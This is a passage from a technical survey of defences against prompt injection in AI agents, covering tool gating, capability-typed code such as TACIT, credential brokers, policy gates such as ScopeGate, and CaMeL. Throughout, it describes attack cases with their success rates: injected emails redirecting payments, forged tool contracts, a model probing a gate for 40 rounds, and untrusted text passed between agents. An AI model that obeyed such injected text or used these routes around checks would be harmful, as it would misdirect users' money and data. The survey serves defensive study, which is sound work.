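The host chooses the safe route when λ is above 1.25. At λ = 2, the risky step scores 9 and the host rejects it, but at λ = 0.5 it scores 3 and the host chooses it.

Iyer and Babu contrast gating with guardrails, which check a call after the model has chosen it. Gating applies its rule before the model chooses, so there is no call to refuse unless the model tries to call a tool it was not shown. Strictly speaking, gating is still a form of denial, like the disabled tools in Pi.

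### What the gating tests measured

The benchmark, RiskGate, has 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a high-risk tool looks useful even though the agent is not yet authorized to use it or the task does not need it. Each of these 80 tasks has three phrasings of an injected instruction, giving 240 attack trials per method. The main comparison used a simulated agent that obeys every injected instruction if it can see the tool the instruction calls for.

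| Menu | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed | Authorization tasks over-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 26.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword, top ten | 2.66 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| State-aware | 1.51 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Causal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% | 50% |
| Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

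Any agent would have scored zero for injection, because the host removes the targeted tool and accepts no call to it. The informative figures are in the last two columns, which show that at λ = 2 the host did not also withhold tools that the tasks needed. The tests cannot show that gating helps agents finish tasks, because the simulated agent finished all of them even with the full menu.

At λ = 0.5, half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. In these tasks, the search selected a one-step shortcut over the longer, authorised route, and the gate then removed the shortcut's tool. The algorithm's fourth step should have offered a way to get authorisation, and Iyer and Babu do not explain why it didn't. The printed formula also doesn't show why a larger penalty fixes the problem, since the authorised route ends in a risky tool too and incurs the same penalty. Their follow-up paper describes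 a version in which the penalty applies only while authorisation is missing, which would favour the authorised route.

Iyer and Babu then repeated the 240 trials per method, for causal filtering and gating only, with each of seven hosted models, including three Claude models, three Amazon Nova models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the injected call in exactly 25% of trials under causal filtering and never under gating, and every model completed all the tasks that required authorization. The 25% matches the share of tasks built with a risky shortcut, which was 20 of 80. Seven quite different models would be unlikely to agree so exactly if their own judgement had affected the results. The menus were very short, and the test forced the models to call a tool where the platform allowed it, so most outcomes probably depended on which tools were on the menu.

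Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, and they say the most important gap is the lack of a test on someone else's benchmark. Alhindi's results on AgentDojo partly fill that gap for per-task menus. They do not show whether a host can plan the right menu at each step of a real task, where nobody has written the goal down as a set of facts.

### Who can open the gate

The gate relies on the authorization variables being accurate, so Iyer and Babu require that only trusted sources set them, such as a user confirmation or a system check. Tools that copy outside text into the state must never set them. If an attacker's email could set `recipient_confirmed`, the attacker could use it both to open the gate and to request the message that the gate was meant to stop.

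In 240 trials in which the injected text set the variable, the attack success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as under causal filtering with no gate. The other attacks still failed because their tools were not on a path to the goal.

The benchmark's own contracts come close to breaking the rule. `read_email` brings in the attacker's text and also sets `recipient_confirmed`. Iyer and Babu specify that it sets this from verified metadata, not the message body, so the guarantee depends on the tool keeping the two separate. In another contract, `read_file` sets `deletion_approved`, so opening a file counts as approval to delete it. In a real deployment, the user would presumably have to approve the deletion.

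An attacker might also corrupt the contracts, for example through a registry that includes other companies' tools. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, tested this on eight high-risk tools. False preconditions and effects together put the dangerous tool on the menu every time, because the planner then mistook it for the best route to the goal. A false risk level alone, or a missing authorization requirement alone, worked in a quarter of cases. Raising λ as far as 100 did not stop the combined attack. Their defence compares contracts with signed reference copies and checks what each tool does when it runs. It stopped every attack they modelled, on the assumption that nobody can alter the reference copies.

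### Withholding combinations of tools

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and rating the risk of each tool does not capture this. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the best-known case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can make an agent with all three send them private data, but removing any one of the three prevents the attack. Counting tools does not help, because a single tool server can supply all three. For example, GitHub's official server let agents read public issues that anyone could write, read private code and publish changes.

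Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule follows the form of a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, under which programmers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, compares this guideline with the trifecta.

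`read_mail` gives the office assistant the first two of Meta's properties, and `pay_invoice` gives it the third. Removing `pay_invoice` would satisfy the rule by omission, but denial can also satisfy it. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the third property no longer counts if the assistant can send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's combination of properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

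*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies such a rule automatically. After other components propose permissions for a task, a fixed filter removes forbidden combinations. In the paper's example, an agent that can read the company database cannot also email outsiders or make web requests. This works only if the policy covers every tool that can send data out, which is hard to guarantee because, as Willison points out, loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough.

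In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft, not other harmful actions. He welcomed Meta's rule because it includes state changes, but objected that its diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and state changes as "safe", since such an agent can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can make only low-stakes changes, for example inside a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a developer counts as sensitive. Meta also warns that the rule does not replace least privilege, and that supervision fails if users approve requests blindly.

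Alhindi found another gap when agents work in teams. In the test, five agents processed invoices together, and only one could read suppliers' emails. Each agent satisfied the Rule of Two by itself, but the agents passed text to each other, so untrusted text could reach four agents that also had private data and could change state. Alhindi sent the team an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and that agent changed the account in 7. The attacker received no money during the test, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

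Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no account changed. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields. *L3M* (2026) describes a comparable design for free text. A separate model with no tools reads an untrusted page and can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker can still cause a wrong answer but cannot pass on an instruction.

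### When the task needs the dangerous tool

Every attack that succeeded against Alhindi's restricted agent used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent used `send_money`, which it had been given to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that carried out the attacker's goal directly, the kernel stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that had worked with every function available. The other 67 needed only the functions the task required.

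Risk-Aware Causal Gating has the same limit. `recipient_confirmed` doesn't record which address was confirmed. Once it is true, the host shows the model `send_email`, and the model fills in the recipient. The user may have confirmed Dana, but the message could go to someone else. Iyer and Babu say their method does not prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool.

A developer can sometimes remove the dangerous argument from a tool, as Quarkslab did with the patient's number. A tool that only replies to the sender of the current email has no recipient argument for the model to fill in. But leaving tools off the menu can't separate a payment to the right supplier from a payment to the wrong one, so the host has to check the arguments of each call.

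## Giving agent-written code only the references it needs

Leaving tools off an agent's tool list limits an agent that requests tools one at a time. But many agents now write short programs that call several tools, and such an agent's list may contain only one tool, for running code. The agent's authority then depends on what its programs can reach.

Developers like this design partly because it reduces the amount of text a model has to process. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) reports that Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers, found that turning a tool server into a programming interface can cut that text by 81%. Cloudflare's own tool server has only two tools, but programs written for it can use the company's entire interface, so a filter that ranks or removes tools would have almost nothing to filter.

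Suppose the office assistant writes a Python program to add up a month's invoices. An ordinary Python program has all the ambient authority of the account it runs under, whatever the tool menu contains. To omit the power to pay, the builder must ensure that the program starts with no reference through which it could make a payment and cannot obtain one while it runs. This requires control over the language and the runtime (the software that executes the program).

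An operating-system sandbox partly limits what the program can reach by restricting which files and network addresses it can use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may need to read a confidential contract and also exchange text with the cloud model that drives it. A sandbox has to allow both, so it cannot stop a program from sending the contract's text to the model.

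### Three properties of the language

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) to close this gap. They require three properties of any language in which an agent writes its programs:

- Capability safety: a program cannot forge a capability or drop the requirement to have one.
- Capability completeness: capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, apart from effects that the runtime can contain.
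- Local purity: the language can express that a particular part of a program uses only certain capabilities, or none at all.

Withholding a payment reference from a program works only if the program can't create one from a string and no library function can reach the bank without one. These two requirements come close to the object-capability model that Miller and Shapiro describe.

Under that model, a program that summarises contracts needs references to both the contracts and an output, and it could misuse the two together. Local purity adds a way for the builder to require that the part of the program handling the contract text has no access to any output. Odersky and colleagues argue that older capability languages cannot enforce this because they check references only while a program runs.

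### How TACIT checks and runs a program

TACIT is a tool server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The model writes its programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose language. Each program then goes through these steps:

1. The host passes the program to TACIT as the argument of a tool call.
2. The Scala compiler checks it in "safe mode", which forbids features that could hide a capability. These include unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets code look up other code by name at run time.
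3. If the check fails, none of the program runs, and the model receives the compiler's error messages.
4. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the program, which can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's own library.

The check relies on an experimental Scala feature called capture checking. A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a string. With capture checking, it also lists the capabilities that the value may use. If `f` is a reference to a file, a function that writes a string to that file has this type:

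String ->{f} Unit

The function takes a string, returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use `f`. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capability list, so it is pure, meaning it can compute a new string but cannot write a file, contact a server or print anything. The compiler infers most of these lists. Each list must include every capability the function uses and may include others.

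Languages built on the older object-capability model forbid global references because any code could use them. With these lists, TACIT can permit global references, since a function that uses one has to show this in its type.

To read files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a directory and a block of code. The library creates a reference to the directory, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends. If a program tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the program, because the function's type would have to list the directory reference, which has no meaning outside the block. TACIT provides similar blocks for running commands and for contacting network hosts.

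This design relies partly on denial because the compiler cannot determine which paths a program will compute. The library therefore checks each path at run time and rejects any outside the requested directory. The program's code also specifies which directory, hosts or commands to request, and every program starts with the general input-output capability needed to request them. To withhold a directory completely, a builder therefore has to make the library refuse requests for it or keep it off the machine.

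### One accepted program and one rejected

TACIT treats the model that drives the agent as untrusted, even as a possible attacker. When a program reads a file the user has marked as classified, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program cannot take the text out. It can only apply pure functions to the text through the wrapper's `map` method, which wraps the result again.

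This program, adapted from the paper's examples, measures the length of a classified invoice. It compiles and runs:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/data/secret/invoice.txt")
  println(invoice.map(text => text.length))
}
```

The function passed to `map` only computes a length. The program prints outside that function, where it may use the input-output capability but has only the wrapped result. TACIT shows the actual length in the user's terminal and sends the agent `Classified(****)`.

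The compiler rejects the next program, which moves the printing inside `map`:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/data/secret/invoice.txt")
  invoice.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Here the function can read the invoice's text and calls `println`, which needs the input-output capability. Its type therefore lists that capability, but `map` accepts only a function whose type lists none. The compiler reports a type mismatch, and TACIT never opens the file. Writing the text to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason.

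An agent can still use a document it cannot read. The library includes a function that sends wrapped text to a separate model, which the user trusts and may run locally, and returns a wrapped answer. The agent can use this function to summarise a contract and then save the summary, without receiving the contract's contents. A hidden instruction in the contract would reach only the trusted model, which has no tools.

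The wrapper lasts for the whole conversation. If the user asks a follow-up question, the agent's next program can reuse the wrapped summary, but the earlier program's directory reference no longer works.

### Results with TACIT

Odersky and colleagues first tested whether secrets leak. They gave an agent a small software project with a directory of passwords, access keys and confidential documents. In 120 trials, they paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected instructions. In another 11, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have authority to see them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as ordinary text.

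| Model | Kind of trial | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injected instruction (120) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user (11) | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injected instruction (120) | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user (11) | 0 | 8 |

The zeros for wrapped secrets are expected from the design, as were the zeros in the tests of Risk-Aware Causal Gating. They support the claim that the implementation works, but the injected instructions were not a hard test, since they succeeded in only 3 of 240 trials even without wrapping. Most of the measured benefit comes from the malicious requests, which succeeded in 10 of 22 without wrapping.

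Wrapping the secrets did not stop the agents from finishing ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 99.2% of the 120 trials with wrapping and 83.3% without. MiniMax M2.5 answered correctly in 90.0% with wrapping and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup caused the large difference for Sonnet. The model often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injected instruction.

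They also moved the four standard domains of AgentDojo to TACIT. The functions that read emails, messages, files and reviews returned wrapped text, so the model in charge did not read the attackers' instructions. The benchmark counted one of 1,926 attacks on two models as successful. In that attack, the user had asked for a hotel booking, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but the attack counted as successful because the agent quoted the reviews and the benchmark searches only for the attacker's text.

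The comparison was with CaMeL, an earlier system that tags values with their sources while a program runs. CaMeL also allowed one attack. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed.

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
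| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues describe these completion rates as comparable. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT was about 29 points behind in the workspace domain and 21 points behind in Slack. They did not include an undefended agent, so the port does not show how much the protection reduces task completion or how many attacks these models would have resisted without it.

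Two other benchmarks, which don't involve attacks, tested whether models perform worse when they have to write typed programs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models each scored higher with TACIT's kind of interface than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points across airline and retail tasks. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data types and the compiler's error messages, so the gains may have little to do with capabilities. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of about five bugs.

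Programs rarely failed to compile on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and domain, 0.32% to 7.93% needed another attempt, and those averaged fewer than 1.4 retries. A typical check took under a second.

### Where the compiler's guarantee ends

If a program starts an external command, the compiler cannot check what that command does. Protection then depends on the list of permitted commands, and some commands can do much more than they appear to. For example, a build tool normally runs other code. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific commands and adding an operating-system sandbox.

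The guarantee also doesn't cover side channels. A pure function cannot print a secret, but it can take longer for some secrets than for others, so someone who times it learns a little about the content. Error messages could also leak information, so TACIT catches errors at run time and hides the ones that arise from classified text.

The guarantee also depends on code that safe mode does not check. A library author can mark a component with `@assumeSafe` to exempt it from the restrictions, for example because it keeps a private cache that no other code can observe. The author then has to verify by hand or by formal proof that the component is safe. A mistake could give every agent that uses the library an uncontrolled power. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system behind capture checking, but they have yet to prove that safe mode delivers capability safety and local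 purity. The types also cannot ensure that the trusted model's service forgets each document before it handles the next.

Finally, a program can satisfy the compiler and still do the wrong thing, such as paying the wrong supplier.

### What the code holds at the start

TACIT gives every program the same library. Other designs differ in what the code can reach when it starts and in how careful the builder has to be about that access.

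LACUNA has the model fill gaps in a program that a developer has already written. It dates from May 2026, after TACIT, and its team includes everyone who wrote TACIT. The developer might write `agent[Int]("add up the unpaid invoices")`. When the program reaches that line, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there, including that it produces a whole number, as `Int` requires. The new code can use every variable, function and tool visible at that point in the program, so the developer sets the agent's authority by choosing where to put the line. Code written inside a block that has a file reference can read the file, but it cannot send the contents anywhere if no network reference is visible.

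LACUNA, like TACIT, accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. It writes code that subtracts the 50 but then returns a sentence instead of the number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. An ordinary script would have changed the balance before anyone discovered the mistake.

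This arrangement's weakness is that a large program usually has many things in scope at any given line. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler enforces the scope but does not choose it, and that any unneeded capabilities given to the code are again exposed to attack. A developer can narrow the scope by putting the call in a separate function that receives only what the task requires. Capture checking is optional in LACUNA, and without safe mode the code can also use reflection or start other processes.

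On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain, but attackers succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point loss is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's code on retail tasks and 89% of a weaker model's code on telecom tasks. TACIT's small gains on τ²-bench were measured with other models, so they may not carry over to every model that has to write Scala.

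Cloudflare relies on the runtime instead of on types. Its Dynamic Workers run each piece of agent-written code in its own small JavaScript environment. They became available to all paying customers as a test version in March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026). The host passes in an object called `env` that contains references to chosen services. In Varda and colleagues' example, `env` contains only a reference to a chat room, and the host blocks network access. The code can read and post messages in that room but has no way to name another room or service.

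The builder has to cut off the network explicitly. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* documentation describes a setting called `globalOutbound` that controls network access. If the builder sets it to `null`, every attempt to connect fails. If the builder leaves it out, the code inherits the host's network access, which usually covers the whole public internet. Omitting the setting can therefore give otherwise carefully limited code a lot of ambient authority.

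Endo, an open-source project for capability-secure JavaScript, runs code in compartments that start with only the basic language and the objects their creator passes in. By default, the code has no access to files or the network. Endo's Familiar demonstration applies this approach to AI agents.

Varda and colleagues also argue for omission on practical grounds. They find it easier to write a small interface that contains only the permitted functions than to filter the code's ordinary web requests, because a filter would have to account for every address, header and parameter that might change what a request does. The host can also set fixed details in Cloudflare's references for each program, which is one way to tie a payment reference to a single supplier.

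The Cloudflare design does not control what a program does with data once it has the right references. Code that can read a confidential chat room and post to a public one can copy confidential messages to the public one. TACIT can prevent this by wrapping the confidential messages, whereas a Cloudflare host would have to put the two references in separate programs. The isolation can also fail. Varda and colleagues say security bugs are more common in V8, the JavaScript engine they use, than in the software that separates virtual machines, so Cloudflare adds further layers of protection. But each environment starts in a few milliseconds, so a host can create a new one for every task and discard it afterwards, with no authority left over for the next task.

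### Keeping the secret outside the agent

Most outside services require a password or access token, and anyone with a copy can often use it from anywhere. Bhinder, an engineer at TRM Labs, argues in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (2026) that a sandbox is useless once the agent inside it can read the password or token.

A credential broker keeps the key in a separate process. In a simple version from a tutorial by ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning systems, the agent's code sends a request to an internal wiki without a token, and a proxy adds the token and forwards the request. The code receives the wiki's response but never the token. Docker does something similar for agents in its sandboxes. The secrets for tool servers stay on the host machine, and a gateway there logs in on the agents' behalf. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists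 versions from Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, so the idea has spread quickly among companies that host agents.

Developers disagree about whether an agent should hold any credentials. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft internet specification, proposes a broker that keeps the long-lived keys and issues agents temporary keys with narrow permissions. The agentgateway project (2026), which makes a proxy for agent traffic, objects that a temporary key is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. It prefers to have the proxy add the real key only as a request leaves. This protects better against theft, but every request then has to pass through the proxy.

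Another option is to make a stolen token useless. *The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock for Cloudflare, describes a design in which the broker issues a token for a single task and ties it to a second key. The host signs each request with that key and never gives it to the model. Under the existing standard, the signature covers the type of request and the address but not the contents. It therefore proves which host sent a payment request but doesn't restrict the amount or the payee, so the host has to check those details and then send exactly the request it checked.

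All these designs, like the placeholder tokens in Anthropic's sandbox, protect the secret better than they limit its use. If the office assistant follows an instruction in a supplier's email to pay a new account, the broker adds the token as it would for any other payment and so becomes a confused deputy. By the strict definition, the builder has omitted the token but not the power to pay, because the assistant's access to the broker is a handle.

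The builder can also limit the power by combining the broker with a narrow reference. Silverlock describes a finance agent that compares two sets of accounts every night and reports the result to a fixed chat channel. Its reporting function accepts only the identifier of a stored result, which contains a status and some totals but no free text. The agent has no general function for sending messages, so an instruction hidden in the accounts cannot make it use one to send the accounts to an outsider. Silverlock notes that information could still leak if someone compromised the approved channel or if the result format allowed too much detail.

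This works because the nightly report always has the same form and destination, but emails and payments vary too much for a builder to set every detail in advance. The agent platform Onyx therefore hides its secrets behind a proxy and also pauses risky actions, such as sending an email or deleting a record.

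## Checking each call against a policy

A builder who cannot fix the payee and amount in advance has to leave `pay_invoice` available to the assistant and decide whether to allow each payment when it is requested. A policy gate can make this decision, but how well it does so depends on which facts about the call it receives and whether every payment passes through it.

### One payment through ScopeGate

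Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes a gate called ScopeGate, whose decision procedure is about twenty lines long and involves no language model. Suppose a supplier's email has led the office assistant to request a payment of 4,800 euros to an account the company has never used. The company's policy lists the approved supplier accounts and sets a ceiling of 5,000 euros. ScopeGate checks the request in this order:

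1. Tool name: the gate refuses any tool that the policy does not list. The policy lists `pay_invoice`, so the check continues.
2. Argument values: each restricted argument must have a value on the policy's list. The new account is not on it, so the gate refuses and the payment function never runs.
3. Amount: if the email had named an approved account, the gate would next require a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The 4,800 euros would pass.
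4. Context: the policy can require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The key has to come from a trusted part of the host, not from the model.
5. Default refusal: the gate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats any error of its own as a refusal.

Small details of the code can determine whether a check works. An early prototype tested whether the amount was above the ceiling, which let through the special value "not a number". The current version requires the amount to lie inside the range, so it refuses that value.

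Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even while someone is drafting it offline. Otherwise, an email that can change the requested account might also add that account to the approved list.

ScopeGate would still allow a payment to the wrong approved supplier. Its published algorithm also doesn't keep a running total, so ten payments of 4,800 euros would each pass if each had a key.

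### Showing a tool is not authorizing a call

Mellafe Zuvic's main argument is that developers confuse what the paper calls "capability gating", which determines which tools the model can call, with authorization, which determines whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed for the user. A host that checks only the tool's name and the format of the arguments leaves authorization to the model, which has been reading text from other people, possibly including an attacker. An attacker's account number, for example, would usually pass the format check.

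To see whether common software makes this mistake, Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the policy does not permit them.

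LangChain finds the tool by name, usually validates the shape of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but they have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and relies on a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

In a demonstration, a fixed output, used in place of a deceived model, requested that a merchant's payout account be changed to the attacker's. LangChain's standard code made the change in a mock payment system, but ScopeGate refused the request. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability, since these projects leave the check to the developer, and the audit did not cover any checks Stripe's remote servers may add. A developer who assumes that the toolkit does the checking would still have a confused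 deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority.

In a companion test of 27 models, injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Mellafe Zuvic then gave another model, GLM-5.2, the gate's reasons for refusing and let it try to get past the gate for 40 rounds. The model made 29 unauthorized requests, and the gate refused them all. The gate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

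These results mainly confirm that the code does what it should. One person wrote both the gate and the attacks, the payments were mocked, and the approved list in the payment tests held a single account. The ten legitimate calls are too few to rule out over-blocking, because a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

### Rules that follow the task

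A single set of rules for every task is either too broad to stop attacks or too narrow for some of the work. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) therefore uses a language model to write rules for each task. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can restrict its arguments, such as by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.

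The model also proposes changes to the rules after each tool result. This is the arrangement that Mellafe Zuvic rules out, because the result may contain an attacker's text. Progent's protection is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

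Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the policy model proposes adding three tools, and this expansion needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts messages to that name, which needs no approval. A later email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy model follows it and proposes adding `send_email`, that is also an expansion and needs approval. However, the legitimate expansion also came from an email, and the solver cannot distinguish between the two, so the approver has to.

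Against an undefended agent using GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of trials on AgentDojo and 70.3% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, with little effect on completed tasks. In these runs the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, so the reduction came from the policy model's judgement in writing the rules, not from the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

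Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two kinds of tool apart without knowing in advance which to trust. Rules they wrote by hand using that knowledge stopped all of these attacks.

### Checking where a value came from

ScopeGate and Progent check an account number against a rule about account numbers. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tracks where the number came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request without reading any emails or web pages. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources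 and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

For the invoice, the program would read the email, have the second model extract the account number and the amount, and request the payment. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a step to this program, but it can change the account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, using a formal model, that separating the two models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in values the program uses. To address this second problem, the interpreter would tag the account number as coming from the email, and a policy could then block the payment. However, legitimate invoices also arrive by email, so the policy would need another way to approve their account numbers.

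CaMeL's developers call the tags "capabilities". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such defences, quotes their definition: "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships." These tags only inform the gate's decision and don't grant access to anything. CaMeL is therefore mostly a denial design, although it uses omission for the second model, which has no tools.

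The table compares results on AgentDojo. The first two rows come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), who ran the undefended agent themselves but copied CaMeL's published figures because they could not fully reproduce them. The last two rows come from a later test in *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing defence. The Progent figures are calculated from the differences *SecureClaw* reports between Progent and its own system.

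| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL, published figures, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| CaMeL, later test | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0 of 629 |
| Progent, later test | 60.8% | 53.6% | At least 20 of 629 |

CaMeL's security result held up, but its completion rate varied a lot. The later test used adapters to connect CaMeL and Progent to the benchmark, which may have hurt CaMeL's performance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that CaMeL uses a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units in which models process text) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

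The zero is limited evidence of security because AgentDojo's standard attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model remove suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent read them. This simple filter also scored zero with GPT-4o, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL's advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack to prevent injected steps, because its planning model never reads the attacker's text.

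Many of the lost tasks fail because the planning model has to write the program before it knows what the tools will return. A request such as "do what Alice's email asks" gives it little to plan with. Stronger models seem to handle this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs used no policies on the tagged values, so the figures exclude any further loss that policies cause. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack domain with policies enabled.

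Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can remain vulnerable even when each agent is protected separately. A coordinating agent can copy text from a database into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model then treats the text as a request from its user. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used it, and in none when the agents also passed instructions and data through separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark showed CaMeL's drawbacks but no security benefit.

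Some problems remain even when the plan is safe. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and shows that an attacker can still steer the program into one of its existing branches. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request, which could be a problem if the user pastes in someone else's text.

CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule that an agent must close an incident ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks such a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

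### Model judges and human approval

A gate can also use a language model to check whether a call fits the user's request. The model can handle cases that no rule covers. For example, it could flag a payment when the user asked only for a summary. But its answer is a prediction, so it can be wrong, and an attacker's text may influence it if the model reads the same emails as the agent.

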